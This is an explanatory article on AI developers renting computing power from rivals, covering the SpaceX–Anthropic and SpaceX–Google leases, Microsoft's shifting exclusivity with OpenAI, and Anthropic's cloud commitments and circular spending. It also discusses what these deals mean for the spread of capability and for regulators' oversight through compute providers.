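# Compute rental between rival AI developers: effects on the race and on oversight

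## What it means for one AI developer to rent computing power from another

In compute rental between AI developers, one company that builds AI models pays another such company to use its computers. "Compute" is the industry's word for the computing power that trains and runs those models. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all supply compute to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and to Anthropic, the maker of Claude, while developing models of their own. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, merged with xAI, the maker of the Grok models, in February 2026. It entered the compute rental business that May and now rents xAI's machines to Anthropic and Google.

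A company that rents out compute (the landlord) to a rival (the tenant) strengthens that rival. It also runs, or at least houses, machines that the rival's models depend on, which is why people who want governments to oversee AI have taken an interest in these otherwise ordinary commercial contracts.

### Compute, training and inference

AI models run on accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic the models require, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, but Google and Amazon also design their own accelerators. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how suppliers of compute could help regulators, describes data centres with tens of thousands of accelerators. That scale already looks dated, since Colossus 1, the xAI site in Memphis that Anthropic now uses, has over 220,000 Nvidia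 GPUs according to SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026). IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) puts the site's capacity at more than 300 megawatts.

Frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable of the day, need compute to train models and to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. During training, computers pass an enormous body of text through the model and repeatedly adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters active at any one time and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Inference takes about 2 × N operations per token.

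Training a hypothetical model with 500 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations, or six per parameter for each token. One accelerator that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in practice, would take more than 4,700 years. A cluster of 220,000 would take about eight days if it lost no time coordinating the chips, and longer in practice. Inference takes two operations per parameter for each token, a third as many as training, so it has used as much compute as training once the model has processed 60 trillion tokens for its users.

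A popular service reaches that point quickly, and even more quickly now that models work as agents. IDC's analysts point out that demand is now measured in completed tasks, and that every step of a task, such as planning, searching, writing code or checking it, calls the model at least once. The calculation also leaves out failed experiments and treats training and inference as more separate than they are. Developers now do a good deal of training by having a model attempt tasks and rewarding its successes, and generating those attempts is itself inference.

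Location matters more to a tenant when it rents chips for training than when it rents them to answer users' requests. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results and need a very fast network between them, so developers prefer to have them in one place. Users' requests are independent of one another, so almost any site can handle them. This is probably why small sites have become attractive. ServerNews' *Anthropic и OpenAI переключились на аренду небольших ИИ ЦОД* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, describes Anthropic and OpenAI looking at deals for 20 to 30 megawatts, after a year of signing for hundreds of megawatts and even gigawatts.

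A rental's stated purpose may not show how much it helps the renter train models. Tom Brown, who is in charge of compute at Anthropic, wrote that the company would use Colossus for inference, according to Business Insider's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). IDC describes the deal as covering training too. Even if Brown is right, each rented chip that handles customers' requests can free one of Anthropic's other chips for training.

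### Forms of rental

Heim and colleagues focus on services that give customers access to hardware and enough freedom to decide what to do with it, and exclude those that only offer a ready-made model. Among the services they cover, what the provider controls depends a great deal on how the deal is structured.

In a shared cloud service, the tenant rents machines by the hour from a pool that many customers use. The landlord controls the power, the hardware, the network, physical access to the building and the software that divides the machines among customers, and it can suspend an account remotely. The tenant controls little beyond its own code and data.

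With a reserved cluster, the landlord sets aside a fixed block of accelerators for one tenant, often for years. The landlord still supplies the power, repairs the chips, runs the network and decides who enters the data center. But the tenant usually chooses most of the software, so the landlord can see less of what the tenant is running.

A tenant can also lease a whole data centre and mostly run it, with its own staff, software and network and sometimes its own chips. The landlord keeps the property and perhaps the power supply. It could end the lease or cut the power, but it may see little of the tenant's activity beyond how much electricity it uses. OpenAI's lease of a 10-gigawatt campus (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*) shows how large such deals can be, though SB Energy is not a rival developer.

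Real contracts fall between these forms. The Information's *Desperation to Get Data Centers Online Is Reshaping Companies' Bargaining Power* describes a matchmaking process in which different companies may secure the land and power, build the site, operate it, lend the money and use the machines, and no two contracts look quite alike. This division of roles complicates putting legal duties on "the compute provider". Heim and colleagues mean the entity that owns and operates a data centre, but when a tenant runs the whole site, the owner and the operator are different companies.

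The SpaceX deals seem to be rentals of a very large reserved cluster, although the press calls them leases and Anthropic took what looked at first like an entire site. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus for its stock-market listing, which uses the term "Cloud Services Agreements", and IDC lists networking and operations, along with power and chips, among Anthropic's reasons for choosing SpaceX. If that is right, SpaceX keeps much more control over the machines than a landlord would.

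### Who rents from whom

The table lists the ties between companies that develop AI models. An equity-linked deal combines the rental with an investment by the landlord in the tenant, while an arm's-length lease gives the landlord no such stake.

| Landlord | Tenant | Start | Type of deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | 2019 | Equity-linked |
| Google | OpenAI | 2025 | Cloud contract |
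| Amazon | OpenAI | 2025 | Cloud contract |
| Google | Anthropic | 2023 | Equity-linked |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 2023 | Equity-linked |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | November 2025 | Equity-linked |
| SpaceX | Anthropic | May 2026 | Arm's-length lease |
| SpaceX | Google | June 2026 (signed) | Arm's-length lease |

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study from the US Federal Trade Commission, covers the oldest equity-linked ties. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the date of Microsoft's deal with Anthropic. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reported the second SpaceX contract on the day SpaceX disclosed it.

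Google rents computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic and from SpaceX. Anthropic rents from four of its competitors, and Meta may become the fifth. Meta is building a business to sell its excess compute, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute*. In July, BNN Bloomberg's *Meta in talks to rent some of its billions in AI infrastructure* (2026) named Anthropic as a possible customer. Neither Meta nor Anthropic appears to have announced a contract since.

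### Why a developer rents to a competitor

Accelerators lose value even when idle, so a company that has bought too many, or bought them too early, has a reason to rent them out. SpaceX says in its prospectus, quoted by Business Insider, that its deal with Anthropic lets it "monetize unused compute capacity" while keeping the option of taking the machines back for its own projects. The operating loss of its AI business grew fourfold in a year to more than $6 billion, which Business Insider attributes to cloud costs and the falling value of its GPUs.

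It is disputed whether the capacity was really spare. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, called the Anthropic deal "a blow to the idea that Grok will remain a frontier model", arguing that a company trying to stay at the frontier doesn't give up capacity of either kind. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports both his remark and Musk's answer that SpaceX had already moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2. That answer was fair in early May, but it became weaker when it emerged that Anthropic had also booked capacity in Colossus 2, a correction Willison added to his account in June. Still, according to the prospectus, SpaceX is training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2 while renting capacity to others, so Mollick's conclusion doesn't follow from the contracts alone.

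In July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) linked the rental business to another motive, pressure from analysts to justify SpaceX's valuation. The technology blogger Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, weighed three explanations: financial engineering before the listing, a real shortage of compute, and a real advantage in building data centres quickly. (A REIT is a company that owns property and earns its income from rent.) He concluded that all three probably play a part.

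A company that rents computing power to an AI developer it partly owns has a further motive to do so, because it gains when the developer does well. Before Anthropic's stock-market listing, Fortune (2026) named Amazon and Google as the early investors with especially much to gain from it. Amazon had by then reported a $12.3 billion increase in a single quarter, mainly from its Anthropic stock, according to company accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Some of the investment also returns to the investor as rent. The FTC's staff found that the partnerships they studied require the AI developer to spend a large portion of its partner's money on that partner's cloud, which they call "circular spending".

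### Why the competitor accepts

An AI developer rents computing power from a rival mostly because it can't wait for new infrastructure. IDC's analysts write that the infrastructure for large-scale AI takes years to secure, permit, build and stabilise, and Colossus 1 was already running. Anthropic was so short of compute that it was rationing it. Alderson describes how the company made use during the busiest hours, from 5 to 11 in the morning on the US west coast, count more heavily against subscribers' limits. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes a scramble for compute after demand for Anthropic's coding and office products surprised the company. Anthropic could instead have rented from specialist suppliers that develop no frontier models of their own, such as CoreWeave and Lambda. IDC says it chose SpaceX because SpaceX had a larger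 and more concentrated block of compute to offer.

Google is a more surprising customer than Anthropic, since it designs its own chips and runs one of the largest clouds in the world. According to a summary by Particle News (2026), Google said it needed a short-term bridge to meet unexpectedly strong demand for Gemini Enterprise, its platform for AI agents at work. The contract runs to mid-2029, which is long for a short-term measure. Still, if even Google could not meet the demand from its own data centres in time, the shortage was real and not just a result of poor planning at Anthropic.

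Tenants also want more than one supplier. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* argues that Anthropic has more room for error than smaller developers because it gets its compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. The same analyst distinguishes contracted capacity from capacity that has its power and permits and is running, so a tenant with five contracts may have fewer than five working suppliers.

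### What can spread, and who can intervene

Diffusion, the spread of capability from one developer to another, takes three forms in these deals. In the first, the tenant gets only computing power, which lets it do more training and serving than it otherwise could. It loses access when the contract ends but keeps any model it has trained.

Know-how is harder to take back than computing power. FTC staff found that the partnerships may let the companies place engineers inside each other's organisations. They also found that the partnerships include plans to design chips together and give the landlord data on the tenant's infrastructure needs and the performance of its models. Much of this passes from tenant to landlord, and the staff warn that the landlord may be able to use it to build competing products.

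Some of the partnerships also give the landlord access to intellectual property in the tenant's most advanced models, or let it build those models into its own products. A model could also be stolen, since its parameters may be stored on the landlord's machines. Heim and colleagues count protecting against such theft among a compute provider's tasks.

The FTC's evidence covers only Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The companies' submissions end in September 2024, and FTC staff caution that not every term appears in every deal. SpaceX's announcement of its contract with Anthropic mentions only compute and a shared interest in putting data centres into orbit. Much less information may therefore pass between the companies in an arm's-length lease than in a partnership, though any provider learns roughly how much compute its customer uses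 and how fast that use grows.

So the first thing to ask of each contract is what it spreads: compute, know-how, models or some mixture.

Rental also affects who can monitor or stop a developer's work. Heim and colleagues want compute providers to secure their sites, keep records, verify what customers report and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules. Rental creates an outside party that could do this. When SpaceX trains Grok on its own machines, it is its own provider, but when Anthropic's models run in the same building, SpaceX has some control over a different developer's power and network. Heim and colleagues would apply their rules to self-supply too, so that a developer could not escape them by owning its computers. Because SpaceX competes with Anthropic and also relies partly on its rent, it may have reasons of its own both to intervene and to ignore violations.

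SpaceX knows that its tenant is Anthropic, but it need not know who is using Claude. Checking those users' identities falls to Anthropic unless a contract or a law provides otherwise. By December 2026 some AI startups had more servers than they needed and were quietly looking for takers, according to brokers who spoke to The Information for *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. If a startup sublets its servers, the original landlord may have only the startup's name on file while somebody else runs the chips, unless the startup has to report the new user.

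## OpenAI: from one supplier, Microsoft, to renting from Google and Amazon

From July 2019 to January 2025, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI now also rents computing power from Google, Amazon and others. If any cloud provider could have dictated terms to a frontier developer, it was Microsoft in those years, so its contracts with OpenAI are a good test of how much power a provider has.

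Azure is Microsoft's cloud service. Other companies' software sends requests to OpenAI's models through OpenAI's API (application programming interface). Much of the bargaining was about who could host and sell the API.

| Date | Microsoft could block | Microsoft received | OpenAI agreed to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019, renewed January 2023 | Use of any other cloud provider | Shares of profit and revenue, rights to OpenAI's technology | Its cloud computing, from Azure |
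| January 2025 | New capacity elsewhere, if Microsoft chose to supply it; the API on other clouds | Technology rights and revenue share through 2030 | More Azure services, amount undisclosed |
| October 2025 | The API on other clouds | About 27% of the company, model rights through 2032, revenue share | A further $250 billion of Azure services |
| April 2026 | No other cloud, but products ship first on Azure | Non-exclusive model rights through 2032, capped revenue share through 2030 | No new purchase announced |

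### Exclusive supply, 2019 to 2024

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, and OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure. FTC staff suggest that the move was slow, citing a change to OpenAI's public code labelled "move to azure" from December 2020, 17 months later. This evidence is thin, because the code belongs to GPT-2, a 2019 model that OpenAI had little reason to migrate quickly. Still, moving to another cloud takes time and money, which makes it harder for a customer to threaten to leave.

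In 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer that it had designed to train OpenAI's models and that only OpenAI could use. Microsoft ranked it among the five most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputers. FTC staff point out that other developers might have trouble adapting their models to such a machine, even if Microsoft later opened it to them. The machine was therefore probably worth most when rented to OpenAI, so building it also tied Microsoft to OpenAI.

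When the partnership was renewed in January 2023, Microsoft wrote that Azure would power "all OpenAI workloads across research, products and API services". On its face, this meant OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to rent even a small cluster for experiments from another cloud. By October 2024 Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion. It had a right to part of OpenAI's profits, reportedly up to $92 billion, and until that year it also had an observer on OpenAI's board. OpenAI had committed to spending "billions" on Azure, according to press reports in the FTC study, which don't give a more precise figure.

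Microsoft did not have enough computing capacity to supply OpenAI. It told investors in July 2024 that it was "constrained on AI capacity", and by October The Information was reporting, in an article that FTC staff cite, that OpenAI's leaders thought Microsoft was too slow in providing servers. An exclusive supplier that runs short of chips holds its customer back even if it refuses nothing. Microsoft also had a financial interest in OpenAI, so it had a reason to let OpenAI look for other suppliers.

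### The right to carry on without OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and for a few days the company seemed close to collapse. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, offered to hire Altman. Nadella told an interviewer that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation". He said it also had the people, computing power and data to do alone what the two companies had been doing together.

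Nadella had reason to exaggerate that week, since Microsoft's customers and shareholders wanted reassurance. But later terms support at least his claim about legal rights. Microsoft (2025) described them in October 2025, when the two companies restructured their partnership. Microsoft had rights to the weights (trained parameters) and architecture of OpenAI's models, and to the code for running and fine-tuning them. With those, a company can serve a model to customers and adapt it. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods for developing models, which would help it make the next model.

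Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Its rights to the research methods were to end in 2030, or earlier if an expert panel verified that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

If OpenAI had stopped renting, Microsoft would have kept not only its machines, as any supplier would, but also a legal right to run OpenAI's models on them. The rental and investment deal thus gave a competitor access to OpenAI's technology whether or not OpenAI remained a customer. The deal did not give Microsoft OpenAI's expertise, however. In 2023 most of the people who knew how to train OpenAI's next model worked at OpenAI, which is presumably why Nadella was also trying to hire them.

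The October terms also limit Microsoft. Microsoft wrote that it could "now" pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which implies that its earlier contract had restricted this. But if it uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, the resulting models are subject to compute thresholds. These are well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models at the time. The two competitors privately agreed on a rule based on how much compute goes into a model, an approach better known from proposals to regulate AI. They didn't publish the thresholds or say what happens if Microsoft exceeds them.

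### January 2025: a right of first refusal

OpenAI first responded to the shortage by building data centres. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a $500 billion programme with partners including SoftBank and Oracle. The same day, Microsoft (2025) said it had replaced its exclusive right to supply new capacity with a right of first refusal, which required OpenAI to give Microsoft the chance to supply that capacity before getting it elsewhere. The strength of this right depended on how long Microsoft had to answer and whether it had to match a competitor's price, but Microsoft did not disclose either.

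Microsoft could use its right of first refusal to keep OpenAI's business only where it had chips available or could build capacity in time. Otherwise, it had to let OpenAI rent from other companies.

Microsoft also wrote that it had "approved" OpenAI's ability to build additional capacity, primarily for research and training. So Microsoft evidently still had some say over where OpenAI trained its models, and chose to give part of it up. It kept the API exclusive to Azure through 2030. Microsoft therefore seems to have cared more about who sold OpenAI's models than about where OpenAI trained them. Someone who wanted the cloud provider to monitor the development of new models would have cared more about where they were trained.

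### Why Google supplies its main competitor in chatbots

Google and OpenAI finalised a contract in May 2025 for cloud capacity to train and run models, according to sources in Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI taps Google in unprecedented cloud deal despite AI rivalry, sources say* (2025). The companies had discussed a deal for months, but OpenAI's commitments to Microsoft had stopped them from signing, one source said. This is the most direct evidence that Microsoft's exclusivity blocked a particular contract. It comes from a single anonymous source, though the timing fits. Microsoft still had its right of first refusal in May, so presumably it either declined to supply this capacity or couldn't.

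OpenAI added Google as a supplier that summer, The American Bazaar reported. In July, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent, Alphabet, confirmed the partnership on Alphabet's *2025 Q2 Earnings Call* (2025). Neither Reuters nor Pichai gave a price.

Reuters described ChatGPT as the biggest threat to Google's search business in years, and Google was already short of chips. Its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, had said in April 2025 that it could not meet all of its cloud customers' demand. Analysts at Scotiabank called the deal with OpenAI "somewhat surprising". Pichai explained that Google Cloud is an open platform with a history of supporting AI labs, but this does not make the deal much less surprising.

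The commercial reasons are more convincing. Google expected to invest about $75 billion in 2025, and investors wanted to see a return. Its cloud business, which made up 12% of Alphabet's sales in 2024, competes with Amazon's and Microsoft's for AI developers, and OpenAI had been Microsoft's best-known customer. Google was also trying to persuade more outside companies to use its own accelerators, tensor processing units (TPUs). On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Pichai said supplying TPUs to others brings economies of scale and helps Google invest in the next generation of technology.

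Google might not have achieved much by refusing to rent to OpenAI. Once Microsoft had relaxed its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, OpenAI could rent from Oracle, CoreWeave or Amazon, and Google would have lost the revenue without stopping ChatGPT. This argument is weaker in a shortage, when a competitor that can't rent from Google may have to wait months for chips from someone else. Google seems to have decided to help OpenAI as long as its own research had enough computing power.

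Pichai's account of how Google divides its chips supports this. He told analysts in April 2026 that Google starts with what Google DeepMind, its AI research division, needs to train frontier models. It then makes long-range plans for Google Cloud and for core businesses such as Search and YouTube. Futurum Group's *Alphabet Q2 FY 2026* (2026) reports a stricter order from the July call: work towards AGI comes first, then Search and YouTube, then the platforms through which Google Cloud sells AI models to businesses. The cloud business bears much of the shortage. Pichai said its revenue would have been higher if Google had been able to meet demand.

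This order probably matters most when Google decides what new business to accept. Once it has signed a contract for a fixed amount of capacity, it can't take the machines back whenever DeepMind wants more, but it can rent additional ones. Ashkenazi said in July 2026 that Google would temporarily use more capacity from other providers, even though this would reduce its profit margin somewhat. SiliconANGLE (2026) connects the plan with Google's lease from SpaceX and puts the cloud business's order backlog at $514 billion. There's no way to tell whether OpenAI's contract in particular made the SpaceX lease necessary.

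OpenAI may soon own some of Google's chips instead of renting them. In October 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) and The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* reported the plan, each relying on an anonymous source. OpenAI and Google declined to comment to Bloomberg. A few days later, OpenAI partly confirmed that it would install Google's chips, called TPUs, in data centres dedicated to its models, according to LeMagIT's *L’idée discutable d’OpenAI d’acheter des puces à Google Cloud* (2026).

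When FTC staff wrote their study, developers could use Google's chips (TPUs) only through Google's cloud. By April 2026 Google was selling TPUs directly to some customers, and Pichai mentioned frontier AI labs among those asking for them. A purchase would leave Google with less control than a rental, since Google can't remotely switch off chips it has sold. It could only refuse further orders or perhaps withhold technical support.

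### Amazon, and the end of Microsoft's exclusivity

In the October 2025 restructuring, Microsoft and OpenAI traded concessions. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing capacity and supported OpenAI's wish to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft came out with a stake of roughly 27%, which it valued at about $135 billion, around ten times what it had invested by the previous autumn. OpenAI also committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services over an undisclosed period.

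The Amazon contract came less than a week later, on 3 November (Axios, *OpenAI, Amazon strike 7-year, $38 billion deal*, 2025). Companies rarely negotiate a $38 billion deal in six days, so OpenAI and Amazon had probably started talks earlier and waited until Microsoft's right ended.

The contract averages about $5.4 billion a year. OpenAI (2025) said Amazon would provide hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs to serve ChatGPT and train new models, with all the capacity due before the end of 2026. But Amazon could not sell every model it hosted. The Decoder's *OpenAI's growth obsession continues as AWS becomes the latest megadeal* notes that flagship models such as GPT-5 remained exclusive to Azure and OpenAI's own platform. Amazon's cloud customers could get only the models whose weights OpenAI had made public.

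In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would spend another $100 billion with Amazon over eight years. The extension included about two gigawatts of capacity running on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Amazon would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion of it at once and the rest when certain conditions were met. This turned a plain cloud contract into an equity-linked deal like Microsoft's. The deal also spread technology, because OpenAI agreed to develop customised models that Amazon's teams could adapt for Amazon's own products.

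While OpenAI was reducing its reliance on Microsoft, the extension made it more dependent on Amazon. FTC staff note that the software for programming Trainium works only with Amazon's chips, so a developer that moves to other accelerators has to rewrite part of its code.

Microsoft's remaining exclusivity soon limited what OpenAI could run on Amazon's cloud. Amazon and OpenAI planned to sell a "stateful" service for AI agents, which retains earlier work and context from one request to the next. A stateless API treats every request separately, so the customer's software has to send the model any history it needs. On the day of the Amazon announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that Azure remained the only cloud for stateless APIs to OpenAI's models, and that any stateless requests resulting from a collaboration with Amazon would also run on Azure (Microsoft, 2026).

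The two are hard to separate. A language model generally handles each request on its own, and the surrounding software supplies its memory by sending the relevant history each time. An agent's memory could therefore be stored on Amazon's machines while the model ran on Microsoft's. Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of agents, also involved both companies. Amazon had become the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute it, but under the joint statement it would stay on Azure. Microsoft would earn money either way, since its revenue share also covered OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers.

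The arrangement lasted two months. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced an amendment that lets OpenAI offer all its products on any cloud. The news site index.vn said this ended OpenAI's "legal peril" over the Amazon deal, although neither company mentioned a dispute when announcing the change. Microsoft's shares fell about 3% on the news, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

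Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but OpenAI can now license the same technology to others. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, but the total is now capped. heise's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership* puts the share at 20 percent. These payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI achieves AGI. Microsoft has stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

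OpenAI's products must still appear first on Azure, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. Read literally, this lets OpenAI go elsewhere first only when Microsoft is both unable and unwilling to provide that support, though the wording may be careless drafting in the announcement. The requirement gives Microsoft a head start at most.

### How much of a veto Microsoft had

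Microsoft could stop OpenAI from renting compute elsewhere, and if Reuters' source is right, this veto kept Google out until 2025. But Microsoft gave up the veto in stages as OpenAI's need for compute grew, and received something in return each time, so the veto looks more like a bargaining chip than a lasting means of control.

It is much less clear that Microsoft could have decided what OpenAI developed. In 2023 it could in principle have halted most of OpenAI's work by cutting off its computing, and it had the rights to carry on with the technology itself. Nothing in the companies' statements suggests that Microsoft ever used this power to delay a model or set conditions on OpenAI's research. When OpenAI was in crisis that November, Nadella promised continuity. That makes sense, because Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI and was building products on its models, so cutting OpenAI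 off would have hurt Microsoft too.

The companies now have even more money at stake. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI owed it another $6 billion at the end of that period, according to Prior (2026), who cites Microsoft's annual filing. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that revenue from OpenAI was $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total. That is about two-thirds more than the previous year's quarterly average. So far, Microsoft has not lost OpenAI's business by losing exclusivity, perhaps because OpenAI needs so much compute that it keeps renting more from all its suppliers.

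These figures do not show what share of OpenAI's costs goes to Microsoft, since the annual total combines cloud payments with the revenue share. This makes it hard to estimate how badly a cut-off by Microsoft would hurt OpenAI today. Azure is still OpenAI's primary cloud, and OpenAI has committed $250 billion to it, much more than the $138 billion it has promised Amazon. OpenAI could probably move some of ChatGPT's traffic to other suppliers fairly quickly if they had spare capacity, but a large training run would be harder to move. Microsoft could still cause serious disruption, but it could no longer expect to shut down nearly everything.

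The change also affects oversight of OpenAI through its compute suppliers. In 2023 Microsoft alone could have given a regulator a fairly complete picture of how much compute OpenAI used. Now each supplier knows only about its own part, and OpenAI is adding data centres of its own. A government trying to stop a training run would first have to find out whose machines it was on. Each supplier might be more willing to report a problem now that it would not be risking all of OpenAI's business, but Microsoft and Amazon both have large investments in OpenAI.

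## Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic was already renting compute from Amazon and Google, two rivals that had also invested in it, while OpenAI was still negotiating its way out of an exclusive contract with Microsoft. Microsoft later also became a supplier to Anthropic and an investor in it.

Many of the terms are public because Anthropic had to disclose them before selling shares on the stock market. It filed its registration statement (Form S-1) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026 and amended it several times in November. It blacked out some important details, including chip prices and several conditions attached to the landlords' money (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

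### What the landlords invested and what Anthropic promised

Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to an Amazon quarterly report cited by Cape Fear Advisors. It invested through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. By April 2026 Anthropic was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips.

That month, Anthropic (2026) committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud over ten years. In return it secured up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, about sixteen times as much as Colossus 1. Slightly less than 1 gigawatt of this was due by the end of the year. Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had called Anthropic's failure to acquire enough compute a "strategic misstep",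 GeekWire reported. By then, the two companies were competing for investors partly on how much capacity they had rented.

Google's contracts grew just as quickly. In October 2025, Google agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million of its TPUs and more than a gigawatt of capacity. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom, a chip company that helps develop TPUs, for several more gigawatts from 2027. According to heise's *Anthropic wants over 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity with Google's TPUs*, Broadcom put the figure at 3.5 gigawatts in a filing.

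Microsoft came later and with less money. It pledged up to $5 billion in November 2025, and Nvidia pledged up to $10 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*).

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) set out the contract terms that Anthropic disclosed. The table combines these terms with the earlier announcements. Sean calculated the yearly averages by dividing each minimum by the length of its contract in years.

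| Landlord | Invested | Further financing | Minimum Anthropic must spend | Average per year | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $8.0 billion in notes by 2025, $5 billion in shares in 2026 | Up to $15 billion | $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Trainium |
| Google | $10 billion in shares in 2026, plus earlier sums | Up to $20 billion | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | TPU |
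| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion | None announced | $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | Nvidia GPUs |

Amazon's $15 billion is less than the $20 billion in the April announcement. The other $5 billion may be the option to buy shares in later funding rounds that Amazon mentioned in its quarterly report.

Anthropic owes the minimums whether or not it uses the machines. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can end any of the three contracts only if the provider seriously breaches that contract and fails to fix the breach. It can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft doesn't deliver.

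### The $895 billion total

On 2 November Anthropic disclosed purchase commitments and leases of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The minimum owed to Google had risen by almost $7 billion since the first filing a week earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Another amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year after September 2026 and about half before the end of 2030.

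Contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft account for $276.2 billion, or 31% of the November 2 total. Anthropic's other large contracts include $161.2 billion of equipment leases from Broadcom and up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX's machines. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, with Google among the suppliers, but leaves this estimate out of its table of obligations.

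Anthropic may not have to pay the full $895 billion. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), an investment firm's note that relays other analysts' reading of the filing, reports that about $213.8 billion of it is for contracts that a party can terminate or that depend on conditions, such as a supplier raising the money to build. Even so, Anthropic has committed to spend far more than its customers have committed to spend with it. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) reports that in June 2026 customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

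### How circular spending works

In circular spending, much of an investment returns to the investor as rent. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer for a tenth of its shares, which values the developer at $100 billion. Under the contract, the developer must spend $8 billion on the investor's cloud over two years.

The developer pays the $8 billion as rent, and the cloud company books it as revenue. If the chips, power and staff cost $5 billion, the cloud company makes a $3 billion profit on the rental. In cash, it has paid $10 billion for the shares and $5 billion to provide the service, and received $8 billion, so it has acquired a tenth of the developer for a net $7 billion.

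Now suppose the rented chips help the developer build a better model, and new investors value the developer at $300 billion. If new shares don't dilute its holding, the cloud company has a stake worth $30 billion and can record a $20 billion gain without receiving any cash. The higher valuation also helps the developer raise more money, some of which it may spend on the same cloud.

The revenue in this example is real in that the machines did useful work for a customer. But it's weak evidence that anyone else wants the service at that price, because the seller provided the buyer's money. The arrangement also concentrates the cloud company's losses, because if the developer's models disappoint, the cloud company's shares in the developer lose value just when the developer has trouble paying rent.

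This describes Anthropic's position in early 2025 better than its position now. In the first half of 2025 it spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure, as Zinner notes, so investors had to cover much of the bill. A year later these costs were 55% of revenue, so customers' payments more than covered them. According to the blogger Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion, so on balance very little of the investors' money had returned to the cloud providers or gone anywhere else.

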